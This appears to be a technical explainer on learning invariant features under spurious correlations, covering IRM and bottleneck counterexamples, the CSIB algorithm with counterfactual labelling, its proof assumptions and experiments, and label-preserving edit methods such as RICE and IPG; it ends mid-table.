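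In the first environment of the second counterexample, the invariant feature $Z_v$ is equally likely to be −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 or 4, so its entropy is $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits. The label is 1 when $Z_v$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. The spurious feature $Z_s$ is 1 when the label is 1 and −1 when the label is 0, so its entropy is 1 bit. There is no label noise and the mixing matrix is the identity, so the learner receives $(Z_v, Z_s)$ and the label.

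A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, sums the weighted features to get a score, and predicts 1 if the score is at least zero. The table compares four such classifiers. For examples with label 0, the scores are the negatives of those shown. The last column is for a new environment in which $Z_s$ always has the opposite sign.

| Weight on $Z_v$ | Weight on $Z_s$ | Scores when the label is 1 | Training error | Entropy of the score | Accuracy with $Z_s$ reversed |
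|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2, 3, 4 | 0% | 2.58 bits | 100% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 1 bit | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 3, 4, 5 | 0% | 2.58 bits | 100% |
| −1 | 5 | 3, 2, 1 | 0% | 2.58 bits | 0% |

The third classifier still classifies correctly after the reversal only because $Z_s$ is small. It would misclassify an example with $Z_v = 3$ and $Z_s = -10$.

None of these classifiers makes a training error, so they are all equally good under ERM. For the same reason, the IRM constraint excludes none of them, and adding more environments in which $Z_s$ has the same sign as $Z_v$ does not change this. The spurious classifier is therefore one of many optimal solutions for ERM and IRM, and training may or may not produce it.

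Adding the bottleneck makes failure certain, when before it was only possible. Apart from rescaling, the only solution for the two bottleneck methods gives $Z_v$ zero weight, because any accurate classifier that gives $Z_v$ a nonzero weight has three different scores for each label, and so a higher entropy of 2.58 bits.

In practice, Ahuja and colleagues penalize the variance of the model's output because entropy is hard to optimize directly. The variance penalty also favors the spurious feature here. If all scores must be at least 1 away from zero, a classifier that uses only the spurious feature can achieve a variance of 1, while one that uses only the invariant feature can't get below about 2.4.

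### More environments and larger models

The IRMv1 penalty from Arjovsky and colleagues has a further weakness when spurious features separate the classes. With the usual logistic loss, the spurious classifier in the second row has a penalty (the squared slope of the risk) of about 0.07. If its weight grows from 1 to 10, the penalty falls to about 0.0000002, because the loss is so close to zero that rescaling the classifier barely changes it. In the environment with $Z_s$ reversed, the classifier with weight 10 would have a penalty of about 100, but training does not compute the penalty there.

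*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) gives a general version of this argument. When the training environments are very similar and spurious features can bring the loss low enough, the IRMv1 penalty can be small in all of them but large at test time.

Large models can have the same problem even when the spurious features do not separate the classes in the population. If the input has at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, some hyperplane will almost always separate the training set, whatever its labels. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) studies linear classifiers under these conditions, using data from two labelled environments. In each environment, each class has a Gaussian distribution whose mean depends on a core feature and a spurious one. The paper proves that in some such problems, with 99% probability,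 any classifier that separates the training data by a given margin is wrong at least half the time in the worst environment.

An invariant classifier that separates the data exists in these problems, but no algorithm can reliably identify it from the two samples. Wald and colleagues give a two-stage method that finds a nearly invariant classifier without having to fit every training example. They add that the IRMv1 penalty cannot distinguish between solutions with zero loss, so IRMv1 and ERM reach the same solutions.

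Additional environments help when the spurious feature's error rate varies between them, as it does for colour in colour MNIST. In Deng and Jia's counterexample, the spurious feature makes no errors in training, so its error rate does not vary between training environments.

### The algorithm

CSIB keeps the bottleneck's choice but treats it as a candidate to test. It needs training data, one example drawn from them, a large number $M$ and a labeller who can give the correct label for an edited input. The steps are:

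1. Fit IB-ERM to the data. This gives a feature extractor $\Phi$, here a matrix, and a classifier $w$.
2. Use a singular value decomposition to split the input space into the directions that affect $\Phi(x)$ and the directions that do not.
3. Take the chosen example and set its position along every used direction to $-M$. Make a second version with the position set to $+M$. Keep its position along the unused directions the same in both.
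4. Request the label of each version.
5. If the labels agree, delete the used directions from all the data and return to step 1. If they differ, stop and return the current classifier.

A singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation:

$$\Phi = U \Lambda V^\top, \qquad V = [\,V_1 \;\; V_2\,]$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space. Those in $V_1$ have a nonzero stretch in $\Lambda$, so moving an input along them changes the features. Moving an input along the columns in $V_2$ doesn't change the features, because their stretch is zero.

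For example, suppose the input has two entries and the extractor computes $3x_1 + 4x_2$. The used direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the unused direction is $(-0.8, 0.6)$. The input $(2, 1)$ lies 2 units along the used direction and −1 unit along the unused one. With $M = 10$, the edited inputs are $(-5.2, -8.6)$ and $(6.8, 7.4)$. The extracted feature changes from 10 to −50 in the first and 50 in the second, while the position along the unused direction stays at −1. Both entries of the input change because the extractor uses both.

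The algorithm deletes the used directions by replacing each input $x$ with $V_2^\top x$, its coordinates along the unused directions. The next round of IB-ERM then cannot use the rejected feature to predict the label.

### The counterexample, round by round

CSIB needs two rounds on the counterexample's first environment. Let $M = 10$, and suppose the chosen example is $(Z_v, Z_s) = (3, 1)$, which has label 1.

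In the first round, IB-ERM selects the spurious feature because that feature predicts perfectly with an entropy of 1 bit. The feature uses the second entry of the input, so CSIB edits that entry to create the inputs $(3, -10)$ and $(3, 10)$. The labeller applies the true rule, which depends only on whether $Z_v$ is positive, and labels both inputs 1. Because the labels agree, CSIB deletes the second entry from all the data.

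In round two, only $Z_v$ is left in each training example. IB-ERM has to use it, which gives a classifier with an entropy of 2.58 bits, because no classifier with lower entropy makes zero errors. The edited inputs are $(-10, 1)$ and $(10, 1)$, with $Z_s$ back at its original value. The labeller labels them 0 and 1, respectively. Because the labels differ, CSIB stops and returns the rule "predict 1 if $Z_v$ is at least zero".

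| Round | Feature chosen by IB-ERM | Entropy | Edited inputs | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $Z_s$ | 1 bit | $(3, -10)$ and $(3, 10)$ | 1 and 1 | Delete $Z_s$ |
| 2 | $Z_v$ | 2.58 bits | $(-10, 1)$ and $(10, 1)$ | 0 and 1 | Keep $Z_v$ and stop |

The whole run takes four counterfactual labels. This number does not depend on the size of the training set, because each round tests only one example.

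The bottleneck is still useful even though it first selected the wrong feature, because the test gives a clear answer only if the candidate contains one kind of feature. Suppose CSIB used ERM in step 1, and ERM returned the classifier that weights both features by 1. The used direction would then be the diagonal, and the edited inputs would be about $(-6.1, -8.1)$ and $(8.1, 6.1)$. Their labels would differ because $Z_v$ changed sign along with $Z_s$, so the algorithm would stop with a classifier that still relies partly on the spurious feature.

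### Why IB-ERM does not mix the two kinds of feature

Deng and Jia's Theorem 3 guarantees that CSIB recovers invariant features under their assumptions. The first part of its proof shows by contradiction that each round of IB-ERM returns a classifier that uses only invariant features or only spurious ones. If a classifier used both, another would be just as accurate and have lower entropy.

Write the score of a classifier as $a \cdot Z_v + b \cdot Z_s$. If the spurious feature is a noisy source, substituting its equation gives

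$$a \cdot Z_v + b \cdot Z_s = (A^\top a + b) \cdot Z_s + a \cdot W$$

The right-hand side is a score based only on $Z_s$, plus independent noise. Dropping the noise leaves a classifier with no weight on the invariant features. The proof has to show that this classifier has lower entropy and is no less accurate.

The entropy falls because independent noise always adds uncertainty to a bounded quantity. Someone who knew the noise could subtract it, leaving only the original quantity's uncertainty, so the noisy total is at least as uncertain as the original. The two would be equally uncertain only if the total were independent of the noise, and it isn't, because the largest possible total depends on the noise.

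The accuracy stays the same because the noise averages to zero. Deng and Jia assume in this case that the spurious features separate the classes, so all examples with a given value of $Z_s$ are on the same side of the true labelling rule, whatever their noise. An accurate classifier has to give them all scores with the same sign. Removing the noise leaves the average of those scores, which also has that sign.

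When the spurious features are a noisy copy of the invariant features, we can remove the spurious features instead by the same argument. The score equals $(a + A^\top b) \cdot Z_v + b \cdot W$, and dropping the noise term $b \cdot W$ leaves a classifier that uses only the invariant features.

For label-driven features, Deng and Jia assume that $W_0$ and $W_1$ both have a mean of zero and take at least two values. Under this assumption, averaging also removes the spurious features from the score. The assumption does not hold in their counterexample, where $W_1$ is always 1 and $W_0$ is always −1, but the proof for noisy sources still covers it because the same data could have come from a noisy source. If $Z_s$ is equally likely to be −1 or 1, $W$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and $Z_v = 3Z_s + W$, then $Z_v$ has the six equally likely values above. Averaging turns the classifier with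 weights 1 and 1, whose score is $4Z_s + W$, into one with score $4Z_s$, and the entropy falls from 2.58 bits to 1.

### Why one pair of labels is enough

The proof also assumes that the mixing matrix $S$ is orthogonal, so it can rotate or reflect the features but not stretch or skew them. A direction in the input that IB-ERM uses then corresponds to a direction among the hidden features, and moving along it leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged.

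If the candidate is spurious, both edited inputs keep the original example's invariant features. The labelling rule depends only on those features, so the two labels agree for every example, no matter how large $M$ is.

If the candidate is invariant, let $u$ be its direction among the invariant features. The true rule then looks at the sign of

$$\pm M\,(w^* \cdot u) + c$$

where $c$ is the contribution of the features that stayed fixed. When $M$ is large enough, the first term outweighs $c$ and the two signs differ. Suppose, for instance, that $w^* = (0.6, 0.8)$, the candidate uses only the first invariant feature, and the second has the value 5. Then $c = 4$. With $M = 5$, the two totals are 1 and 7, so the labels agree and CSIB would wrongly delete an invariant feature. With $M = 10$, the totals are −2 and 10, and the labels differ as they should. Any $M$ above about 6.7 works for this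 example.

In the remaining case, $w^* \cdot u = 0$, and the candidate is an invariant feature that the labelling rule does not use but that correlates with the rule's output in training. The labels agree, so CSIB deletes the feature. This does no harm because everything the rule depends on remains.

Label noise does not affect the comparison if the labels are strict counterfactuals, because the same noise then applies to both labels. If the labeller instead made independent errors at a rate of 5%, two labels that should agree would differ 9.5% of the time, and CSIB would stop with the spurious feature.

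### Why the loop ends

Every round except the last removes at least one direction from the input, so CSIB requests at most two labels per input dimension. CSIB never removes anything the labelling rule depends on, so a classifier with an error rate of $q$ always exists for the next round of IB-ERM. The same argument then applies to the smaller dataset, as long as the remaining features still meet the assumptions.

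When the loop stops, the classifier uses only invariant features. It may still differ from the true rule, because several hyperplanes can separate the same training examples. Partly for this reason, the guarantee also requires conditions on which values of the invariant features can appear in new environments.

### The labeller's contribution

The training data in the counterexample could have been the same if $Z_s$ had determined the label and $Z_v$ had only been correlated with it. CSIB would then have sent the labeller the same two inputs in round one, $(3, -10)$ and $(3, 10)$, but the labeller would have answered 0 and 1. CSIB would have stopped immediately and correctly kept $Z_s$.

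CSIB is therefore consistent with Lin and colleagues' impossibility theorem, because the information that separates the two processes comes from the labeller, not the training data. The bottleneck determines only the order in which CSIB tests the candidates.

CSIB checks only whether the labels in each pair agree, which is one yes-or-no answer per round and two for the whole counterexample. These answers are informative because they concern combinations of features that the training environment never produces. In the training data, a positive $Z_v$ always comes with $Z_s = 1$, so more examples from that environment would not include anything like $(3, -10)$. An intervention that set $Z_s$ to −10 would create an environment full of such inputs, and one labelled example from it would rule out the spurious classifier. CSIB constructs the example by editing instead of collecting it, so the labeller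 must be able to make sense of an input unlike any in the training set.

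## How well does CSIB work, and what does its guarantee assume?

Deng and Jia tested CSIB on six small synthetic problems and on colour MNIST. With one training environment, CSIB had the lowest error or tied for it on four of the six synthetic problems. It was also the most accurate method on colour MNIST, but that test used two training environments. The guarantee holds only if the hidden features combine into the input in a particular way, a limitation that none of the synthetic tests could reveal.

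### Synthetic tests with one environment

The synthetic problems build on *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021), a set of small problems meant to show exactly where a method fails. In Deng and Jia's versions, each example has five invariant features and five spurious ones, and the spurious features separate the classes perfectly in the training data.

- **Example 1** imitates the cow and camel photographs. The background always matches the animal, and the animal features are a hundredth of the size of the background features.
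- **Example 2** has spurious features of the noisy source type. They sit very close to 5 or −5, and the invariant features equal them plus a good deal of noise, so the spurious features have lower entropy.
- **Example 3** has label-driven spurious features. They again have lower entropy, but the invariant features separate the classes by a much wider margin.

Each problem also has a scrambled version, marked S, in which a random rotation mixes the ten features into the ten entries of the input. At test time, Aubin and colleagues' suite shuffles the spurious features among the examples. A classifier that relies only on them is then wrong about half the time. These are the average test errors with one training environment:

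| Problem | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM | CSIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 1S | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| 2S | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 3S | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

Example 2 is the case CSIB was designed for. IB-ERM selects the spurious features and gets half the test cases wrong. CSIB first selects the same features, but rejects them after one pair of counterfactual labels and makes no errors.

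CSIB's results vary a lot between runs on 2S, 3 and 3S. Its error on 2S is 0.10 with a spread of 0.20, which is what four runs with zero error and one run at 0.50 would give. CSIB therefore seems either to remove the spurious features completely or to keep them. Deng and Jia attribute the failures to inaccurate entropy minimization and note that the best run on each of these problems had zero error.

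On Examples 1 and 1S, CSIB has the same errors as IB-ERM, so the counterfactual labels made no difference. Deng and Jia attribute this to IB-ERM extracting the invariant features in the first round. That explanation must be incomplete, because an error of 0.46 is close to what the background alone would give.

The first-round classifier probably mixes the two kinds of feature. In Example 1, the animal features and the background features are both noisy indicators of whether the picture shows a cow or a camel. Once the features are on the same scale, averaging all ten halves the noise variance compared with averaging five of one kind, so a mixture has lower entropy than either group alone. Deng and Jia's proof rules out mixtures for label-driven features only if those features average zero within each class, but here the background averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels. Setting a mixture to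 its two extremes changes the animal features too, so the labels differ and CSIB stops.

Example 1 also depends on the background matching every time. When Deng and Jia allowed some mismatches, ERM, IB-ERM and CSIB all reached an error of 0.00 with one environment. With 5% of the labels flipped at random, all three reached 0.05, the lowest error possible.

However, perfect separation may be common when there are many spurious features. Suppose the spurious features are label-driven and take one fixed value per class in each environment. Two environments then give only four distinct points, which are easy to separate in a space with more than four dimensions. Deng and Jia conclude that separation is likely when the number of environments is less than half the number of spurious dimensions.

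### The effect of tuning

Every method in the comparison has settings to choose, such as the weight on a penalty. Deng and Jia's appendix gives results with ten trials of these settings per method. The table compares those results with the main results for IRM and CSIB, again with one environment.

| Problem | IRM, main results | IRM, ten trials | CSIB, main results | CSIB, ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
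| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 1S | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2S | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 3S | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

CSIB now does at least as well as IRM on every problem, and its results on Examples 2S, 3 and 3S are no longer unstable. But IRM also solves Example 2, where the main results report that it clearly fails. The invariance principle can't explain this, because IRM and ERM have the same solutions when there is only one environment. Example 2 has many classifiers with no training errors, some of which rely on the invariant features. IRM's extra penalty probably causes different trials to find different classifiers, and the tuning then picks a good one.

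The tuning can do this because it uses data from the test distribution. The code for the synthetic tests, in szubing's GitHub repository *CSIB*, has a setting for how many test samples to use when choosing between trials. The options are 0, 20, 100 and 500, and the listed commands use 20.

If any of the ten trials happens to find the invariant features, 20 test samples are enough to identify it. A classifier that relies only on spurious features has a one-in-two chance of getting each shuffled test case right, so its chance of getting all 20 right is about one in a million. Aubin and colleagues' original protocol avoided using test samples this way by choosing settings on fresh data from the training distribution.

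All the methods had the same 20 samples, so the comparison is fair. But a user with only one environment would have no such samples, and might see higher errors. Aubin and colleagues' results suggest that the difference could be large. Their ERM had errors of 0.40 to 0.47 on a version of the cow problem in which the background matched the animal 95% to 99% of the time.

### Colour MNIST

The colour MNIST test uses the same proportions as the original, so colour matches the label in only 10% of test images. The two training environments and the test environment have 10,000 images each.

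| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 9.94% |
| IB-ERM | 9.94% |
| IRM | 20.39% |
| IB-IRM | 43.84% |
| CSIB | 60.03% |
| Trained and tested in the same environment | 84.72% |

ERM and IB-ERM almost always follow colour, which is reversed in the test environment, so they are right only 10% of the time. CSIB starts with IB-ERM and then rejects colour, which raises accuracy by about 50 points. CSIB's accuracy should be compared with 75%, the most that any classifier based on shape can reach given the random label flips. The last row of the table can exceed 75% because that model was trained in the test environment and can use the reversed colours.

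The IRM result looks too low. Arjovsky and colleagues reported 66.9% for IRM with the same proportions, which is higher than CSIB's 60%. Ahuja and colleagues also report a 50% improvement for IRM over ERM on this dataset. The table therefore isn't good evidence that CSIB is better than a well-tuned IRM.

This experiment also doesn't test learning from a single environment, because it uses two. CSIB doesn't compare environments, so it might do equally well with only one of them, but Deng and Jia report no such run. The evidence for the single-environment claim comes entirely from the synthetic problems.

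Deng and Jia also do not report how they obtained the labels for the edited images in the colour MNIST test, though they write that counterfactual supervision is "usually conducted by a human". The instructions in szubing's repository cover only the synthetic tests, where the experimenters know the labelling rule and a program can apply it. The labelling method matters because the labels are noisy. If each edited image received its own random label flip, CSIB would often receive two different labels where they should agree, and would keep colour.

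### When the mixing matrix is not orthogonal

Deng and Jia's proof treats the mixing matrix $S$ as orthogonal, but their model requires only that it be invertible. A small example shows that CSIB can fail when $S$ skews the features. Let

$$x_1 = z_{\text{inv}} + z_{\text{spu}}, \qquad x_2 = z_{\text{spu}}$$

This mixing is invertible, since $z_{\text{inv}} = x_1 - x_2$. The hidden features come from Deng and Jia's second counterexample, where $z_{\text{inv}}$ is one of −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4, and $z_{\text{spu}}$ is 1 or −1, with the same sign as $z_{\text{inv}}$. The label is 1 when $z_{\text{inv}}$ is positive.

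IB-ERM again chooses the spurious feature because $x_2$ alone predicts perfectly with an entropy of 1 bit, and any weight on $x_1$ would bring in the six values of $z_{\text{inv}}$. Suppose the chosen example has $z_{\text{inv}} = 3$ and $z_{\text{spu}} = 1$, so the input is $(4, 1)$. With $M = 10$, CSIB sets $x_2$ to −10 and 10 and holds $x_1$ at 4.

| Edited input | $z_{\text{spu}}$ | $z_{\text{inv}}$ | Correct label | Label predicted from $x_2$ |
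|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(4, -10)$ | −10 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| $(4, 10)$ | 10 | −6 | 0 | 1 |

The edit was supposed to change only the spurious feature, but $x_1$ is the sum of both features, so holding $x_1$ fixed while $z_{\text{spu}}$ changes forces $z_{\text{inv}}$ to change by the opposite amount. The two labels differ, and CSIB stops and returns the classifier that uses $x_2$. That classifier is always wrong in an environment with $z_{\text{spu}}$ reversed.

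In this example, CSIB could detect the mistake by comparing the labels with the classifier's predictions, which are wrong for both edited inputs. That check would not work in general. If $x_1$ were $z_{\text{inv}} - z_{\text{spu}}$ instead, the chosen example would be $(2, 1)$, and the edits would give $z_{\text{inv}}$ values of −8 and 12. The labels would then be 0 and 1, the same as the spurious classifier's predictions.

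A smaller $M$ doesn't solve the problem either. With $M = 3$ in the original example, $z_{\text{inv}}$ becomes 7 and 1, the labels agree, and CSIB deletes $x_2$. The remaining entry, $x_1$, still contains both features. The next round produces the rule "predict 1 if $x_1$ is at least zero", which misclassifies an example with $z_{\text{inv}} = 3$ and $z_{\text{spu}} = -10$.

The same calculation works for any invertible $S$. Suppose the candidate feature is $b \cdot z_{\text{spu}}$ for some vector $b$. Moving the input along the direction that CSIB uses changes the hidden features in proportion to

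$$(S^\top S)^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ b \end{pmatrix}$$

If $S$ is orthogonal, $S^\top S$ is the identity matrix and only the spurious features change. In the example above, the expression equals $(-1, 1)$, so each unit added to the spurious feature subtracts one from the invariant feature. A weaker condition than orthogonality also keeps the invariant features unchanged: every column of $S$ for an invariant feature must be perpendicular to every column for a spurious one.

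A correct edit of $(4, 1)$ would change both entries by the same amount, giving $(-7, -10)$ and $(13, 10)$. Both have $z_{\text{inv}} = 3$, so both have label 1. But finding this direction of change requires knowing how the spurious feature enters the input, which the singular value decomposition of the extractor doesn't provide. The synthetic tests couldn't reveal the problem because $S$ was the identity or a random rotation in all of them.

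### Variance in place of entropy

Deng and Jia's proof assumes that IB-ERM minimizes entropy, but their code minimizes variance. They call the two "essentially different" and say that effective entropy minimization is the key to CSIB's success.

Entropy and variance can rank features in opposite orders. Suppose a spurious feature and an invariant feature both have the same sign as the label. The spurious feature has a size of 1 in 90% of cases and 10 in the rest, while the invariant feature's size is equally likely to be 1, 1.1 or 1.2. Entropy favours the spurious feature, which has about 1.5 bits compared with about 2.6 for the invariant one. But variance favours the invariant feature, which has a variance of only about 1.2, compared with 10.9 for the spurious one because of its occasional large values.

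Variance also depends on units, as does the version of entropy used for continuous quantities. In Example 1, the animal features have lower entropy than the background features only because they are a hundredth of the size. The distributions are otherwise the same, and a classifier can undo the difference in scale by using larger weights.

Better estimators exist for related problems. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) estimates the compression term directly from samples, without assuming a particular distribution for the data. Its method outperformed five other deep bottleneck methods on six regression datasets. CSIB is for classification, and it would still need an estimate accurate enough to separate the two kinds of feature.

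### Choosing the settings and labelling extreme inputs

The guarantee also requires the error threshold $r$ to equal the label noise rate $q$. If $r$ is lower, even the true labelling rule makes too many errors to qualify. If $r$ is higher, the bottleneck may drop a feature the rule needs, as long as the resulting error rate does not exceed $r$. A user with one noisy dataset may not know $q$.

The value of $M$ is harder to choose. A reviewer asked Deng and Jia how to compute it, but the published algorithm requires only that it be much greater than zero. How large it must be depends on the labelling rule, which the user is trying to learn.

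Making $M$ very large satisfies the proof but makes the labeller's job harder. In the linear model, every input has a correct label, however extreme. In a real image, a pixel brightness of −10 has no meaning, and a screen would show it as black. Clipping the values to the displayable range would change the edit, so the unused directions might not stay fixed. Even a displayable image could look like neither class, and a labeller forced to choose would be guessing. Since CSIB acts on a single pair of labels per round, one wrong guess can make it delete an invariant feature or keep a spurious one.

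### Nonlinear data

The theorem covers only linear feature extractors and classifiers, and Deng and Jia acknowledge that CSIB may fail on nonlinear data. Splitting the input into used and unused directions works because a linear extractor responds to the same directions for every input. The directions that affect a neural network's features usually vary between inputs, so a large step along one of them can change features that were supposed to stay fixed.

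They suggest applying CSIB to a disentangled representation produced by another model. Such a representation describes each input by hidden variables that correspond to separate causes of variation, such as an object's shape and colour. If a model could learn hidden variables that were a linear transform of the invariant and spurious features, CSIB could look for the spurious features among those variables instead of among the pixels.

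This would leave much of the difficulty to the first model. The linear transform would also have to keep the two groups of features perpendicular, or the edits would fail as they did in the two-feature example. A person would need to see the result of each edit, so the model would have to turn altered hidden variables back into realistic images. Deng and Jia describe the assumptions behind existing methods for learning such variables as "rather strong". One approach relies on side information such as the class label or a record of each example's environment, but that record doesn't help when there is only one environment.

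Theory published in 2026 also relies on differences between environments. Zhou and colleagues study a model in which the invariant features have the same Gaussian distribution everywhere, and environments differ only in how the label shifts the spurious features. If the shifts are the same in every environment, their invariance criterion cannot identify the invariant features. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) has a more positive result, which also covers nonlinear mechanisms. If the causal model is invertible and has no cycles, two auxiliary environments are enough to predict the effects of arbitrary interventions and answer counterfactual questions.

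Neither work builds on CSIB, and no one appears to have published a replication or a nonlinear extension of it in 2025 or 2026.

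## What can be learned from edits that leave the label unchanged?

CSIB needs a labeller because it has no way to tell in advance whether an edit will change the label. For many edits, people already know the answer. A cow on a beach is still a cow, and a handwritten 3 is still a 3 if someone tints it green. A model can learn from such edits without new labels, because its prediction for the edited input should match its prediction for the original. (Edits that flip the label provide a different kind of evidence.)

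Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations* that one training environment is enough if the edits can vary everything in the input except what determines the label. But if the edits miss a spurious feature, the model can come to rely on that feature more than before.

### Causal invariant transformations

Wang and colleagues assume that the label comes from an equation of the form

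$$Y = m(g(X), \eta)$$

Here $g(X)$ is the causal feature of the input, such as an animal's outline, and $\eta$ is noise independent of $g(X)$. The functions $g$ and $m$ and the distribution of the noise are the same in every environment, but the distribution of inputs can change in any way. This model does not require anything to be linear, unlike Deng and Jia's theorem. The rest of the input can correlate with the causal feature, as pasture does with cows. It can also correlate with the noise, as colour does in colour MNIST, where the colour depends on the label after the random flips.

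Their Theorem 1 assumes that $g$ is known. It states that the best predictor based on $g(X)$ in one environment also has the lowest possible worst-case risk across all the environments the model allows. The proof compares this predictor with any other predictor in any environment. For each environment, the model allows a second one with the same inputs but with noise independent of the whole input. In that second environment, the rest of the input adds no information about the label once $g(X)$ is known, so the other predictor cannot do better than the one based on $g(X)$. The predictor based on $g(X)$ has the same risk in both environments, so the other predictor's worst-case risk is at least as high.

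Learning this predictor in practice requires a training environment that includes the values of $g(X)$ that will appear in other environments. For example, a predictor trained only on pictures of cows and camels does not learn how to label a horse.

Nobody can write down the function of the pixels that gives a cow's outline, but people can name changes that leave the outline alone. A causal invariant transformation is a function $T$ that changes the input but not its causal feature:

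$$g(T(X)) = g(X)$$

Replacing the background of a cow photograph leaves the label unchanged. Such edits must be chosen with some care. Wang and colleagues give rotation as an example for handwritten digits, but turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9.

Theorem 2 replaces knowledge of $g$ with knowledge of the set $\mathcal{T}_g$ of all causal invariant transformations. The best predictor based on $g(X)$ is then a solution of

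$$\min_h \; \sup_{T \in \mathcal{T}_g} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(h(T(X)), Y)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and the average is over the single training environment. One of the transformations in $\mathcal{T}_g$ replaces every input with a standard version that has the same causal feature. For example, it could turn all pictures with a given outline into one picture of that outline on a grey background. After this transformation, any predictor has only $g(X)$ to work with, so none can beat the best predictor based on $g(X)$. That predictor's own risk is the same under every transformation, so no rival has a lower worst case.

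### Why a few transformations can be enough

The set of all causal invariant transformations is usually too large to search. Wang and colleagues show that a subset is enough if it is a "causal essential set". This means that for any two inputs with the same causal feature, some finite sequence of transformations from the subset turns one into the other. For instance, if the full set consists of rotations by 1 to 360 degrees, the one-degree rotation alone is an essential set, because repeating it produces all the others.

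Theorem 3 states that the best predictors based on $g(X)$ are exactly the solutions of

$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(h(X), Y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(T(X)) = h(X) \;\text{ for every } T \text{ in the essential set}$$

If no single transformation in the set changes the prediction, no sequence of them does either. The prediction is therefore the same for all inputs with the same causal feature, so it depends only on $g(X)$.

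In the binary example of Lin and colleagues, the single edit "flip the colour" is an essential set if the labels are generated from shape. Requiring the same prediction before and after the flip leaves only rules based on shape. If the labels are generated from colour, the essential set is "flip the shape". Choosing between the two edits requires knowing how the labels arose.

Exact constraints are difficult to enforce on a neural network, so Wang and colleagues use a penalty instead. Their method, RICE, minimizes

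$$\hat{R}(h) + \lambda \, \operatorname{mean}_i \, \max_{T} \, D\big(h(x_i),\, h(T(x_i))\big)$$

where $\hat{R}(h)$ is the average loss on the training examples $x_i$, $D$ measures how far apart two predictions are and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. For each example, the penalty counts only the transformation that changes the prediction most.

### Experiments with one environment and with several

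Only one of Wang and colleagues' experiments takes all its training data from a single environment. In this simulation, each input is a pair of points that form a triangle with the origin, and the label is the triangle's area plus noise. The direction in which the triangle points is correlated with the noise, so it is a spurious feature. They used five transformations that preserve the area, such as a rotation by 15 degrees. ERM had the lowest error when the test data had a similar spurious correlation and the highest when the correlation was reversed. RICE's error stayed close to the variance of the noise in all the test environments.

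The image experiments used more than one environment. In the first row of the table, each digit has its own colours in training and random colours at test time. PACS contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS combines four collections of photographs. In both, the test environment was a style or collection left out of the training data. CycleGAN is a neural network that learns to translate images from one style into another.

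| Dataset | Source of the transformed images | ERM | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | The original uncoloured digits | 13.3% | 96.9% |
| PACS | CycleGAN, trained on three styles | 85.5% | 88.4% |
| VLCS | CycleGAN, trained on three collections | 77.5% | 79.3% |

In the coloured digits experiment, ERM also trained on the uncoloured digits, so both methods had the same images. RICE did better because it compared each coloured digit with its uncoloured version. Comparing paired images also explains RICE's advantage on PACS, where ERM averaged 85.7% when it also trained on the CycleGAN images, almost the same as without them.

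Wang and colleagues also repeated the PACS and VLCS experiments with labelled images from one environment at a time, and RICE did much better than ERM. But the transformations came from CycleGAN models, which need images from at least two environments.

*Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) provides stronger evidence that a model can learn invariant features from one environment. The method, IPG, uses a small set of image pairs that differ only in the spurious feature. At each training step, IPG first brings the model's internal representations of the paired images closer together, then takes an ordinary learning step. If the model still gives different predictions for too many pairs, IPG makes the ordinary step smaller.

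Waterbirds-100 is a set of composite photographs in which every waterbird in the training data is on water and every landbird is on land. With 124 pairs made by pasting birds onto the opposite background, IPG reached 86.3% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 37.9% for ERM. When the task was reversed, so that the background was the label and the bird was spurious, IPG reached 86.7% with pairs that varied the bird instead, compared with 62.7% for ERM. Since bird and background always agree in training, the labelled images are the same for both tasks, and IPG can learn which feature to use only from the pairs.

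On colour MNIST, IPG reached 67.6% accuracy with 40 pairs and 72.8% with 1,208, close to the 73.1% of a model trained on grey images. Surner and colleagues chose the settings for this test using images from the test environment, as Deng and Jia did in their synthetic tests. IPG did less well at recognizing hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where the spurious feature was gender. Its accuracy on the worst group was 74.7%, below the 81.1% of Just Train Twice, which uses no pairs. One reason is the difficulty of editing a person's apparent gender without also changing their hair.

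### The cost of an unedited feature

Suppose handwritten digits have two spurious features, colour and line thickness. Shape causes the label and matches it 75% of the time. In training, colour matches the label 90% of the time and thickness 85%, and the three features are independent given the label.

With no edits, the most accurate rule is a majority vote of the three features. If the designer adds pairs of digits that differ only in colour and requires the same prediction for both, the model can use only shape and thickness. When these disagree, thickness is more likely to be right, so the best rule always follows thickness, and shape affects only how confident the prediction is. The table gives the accuracy of the best rule for each choice of edits. A "reversed" feature matches the label 10% of the time.

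| Features edited | Resulting rule | Training | Colour reversed | Thickness reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Majority vote | 93% | 67% | 70.5% | 14.5% |
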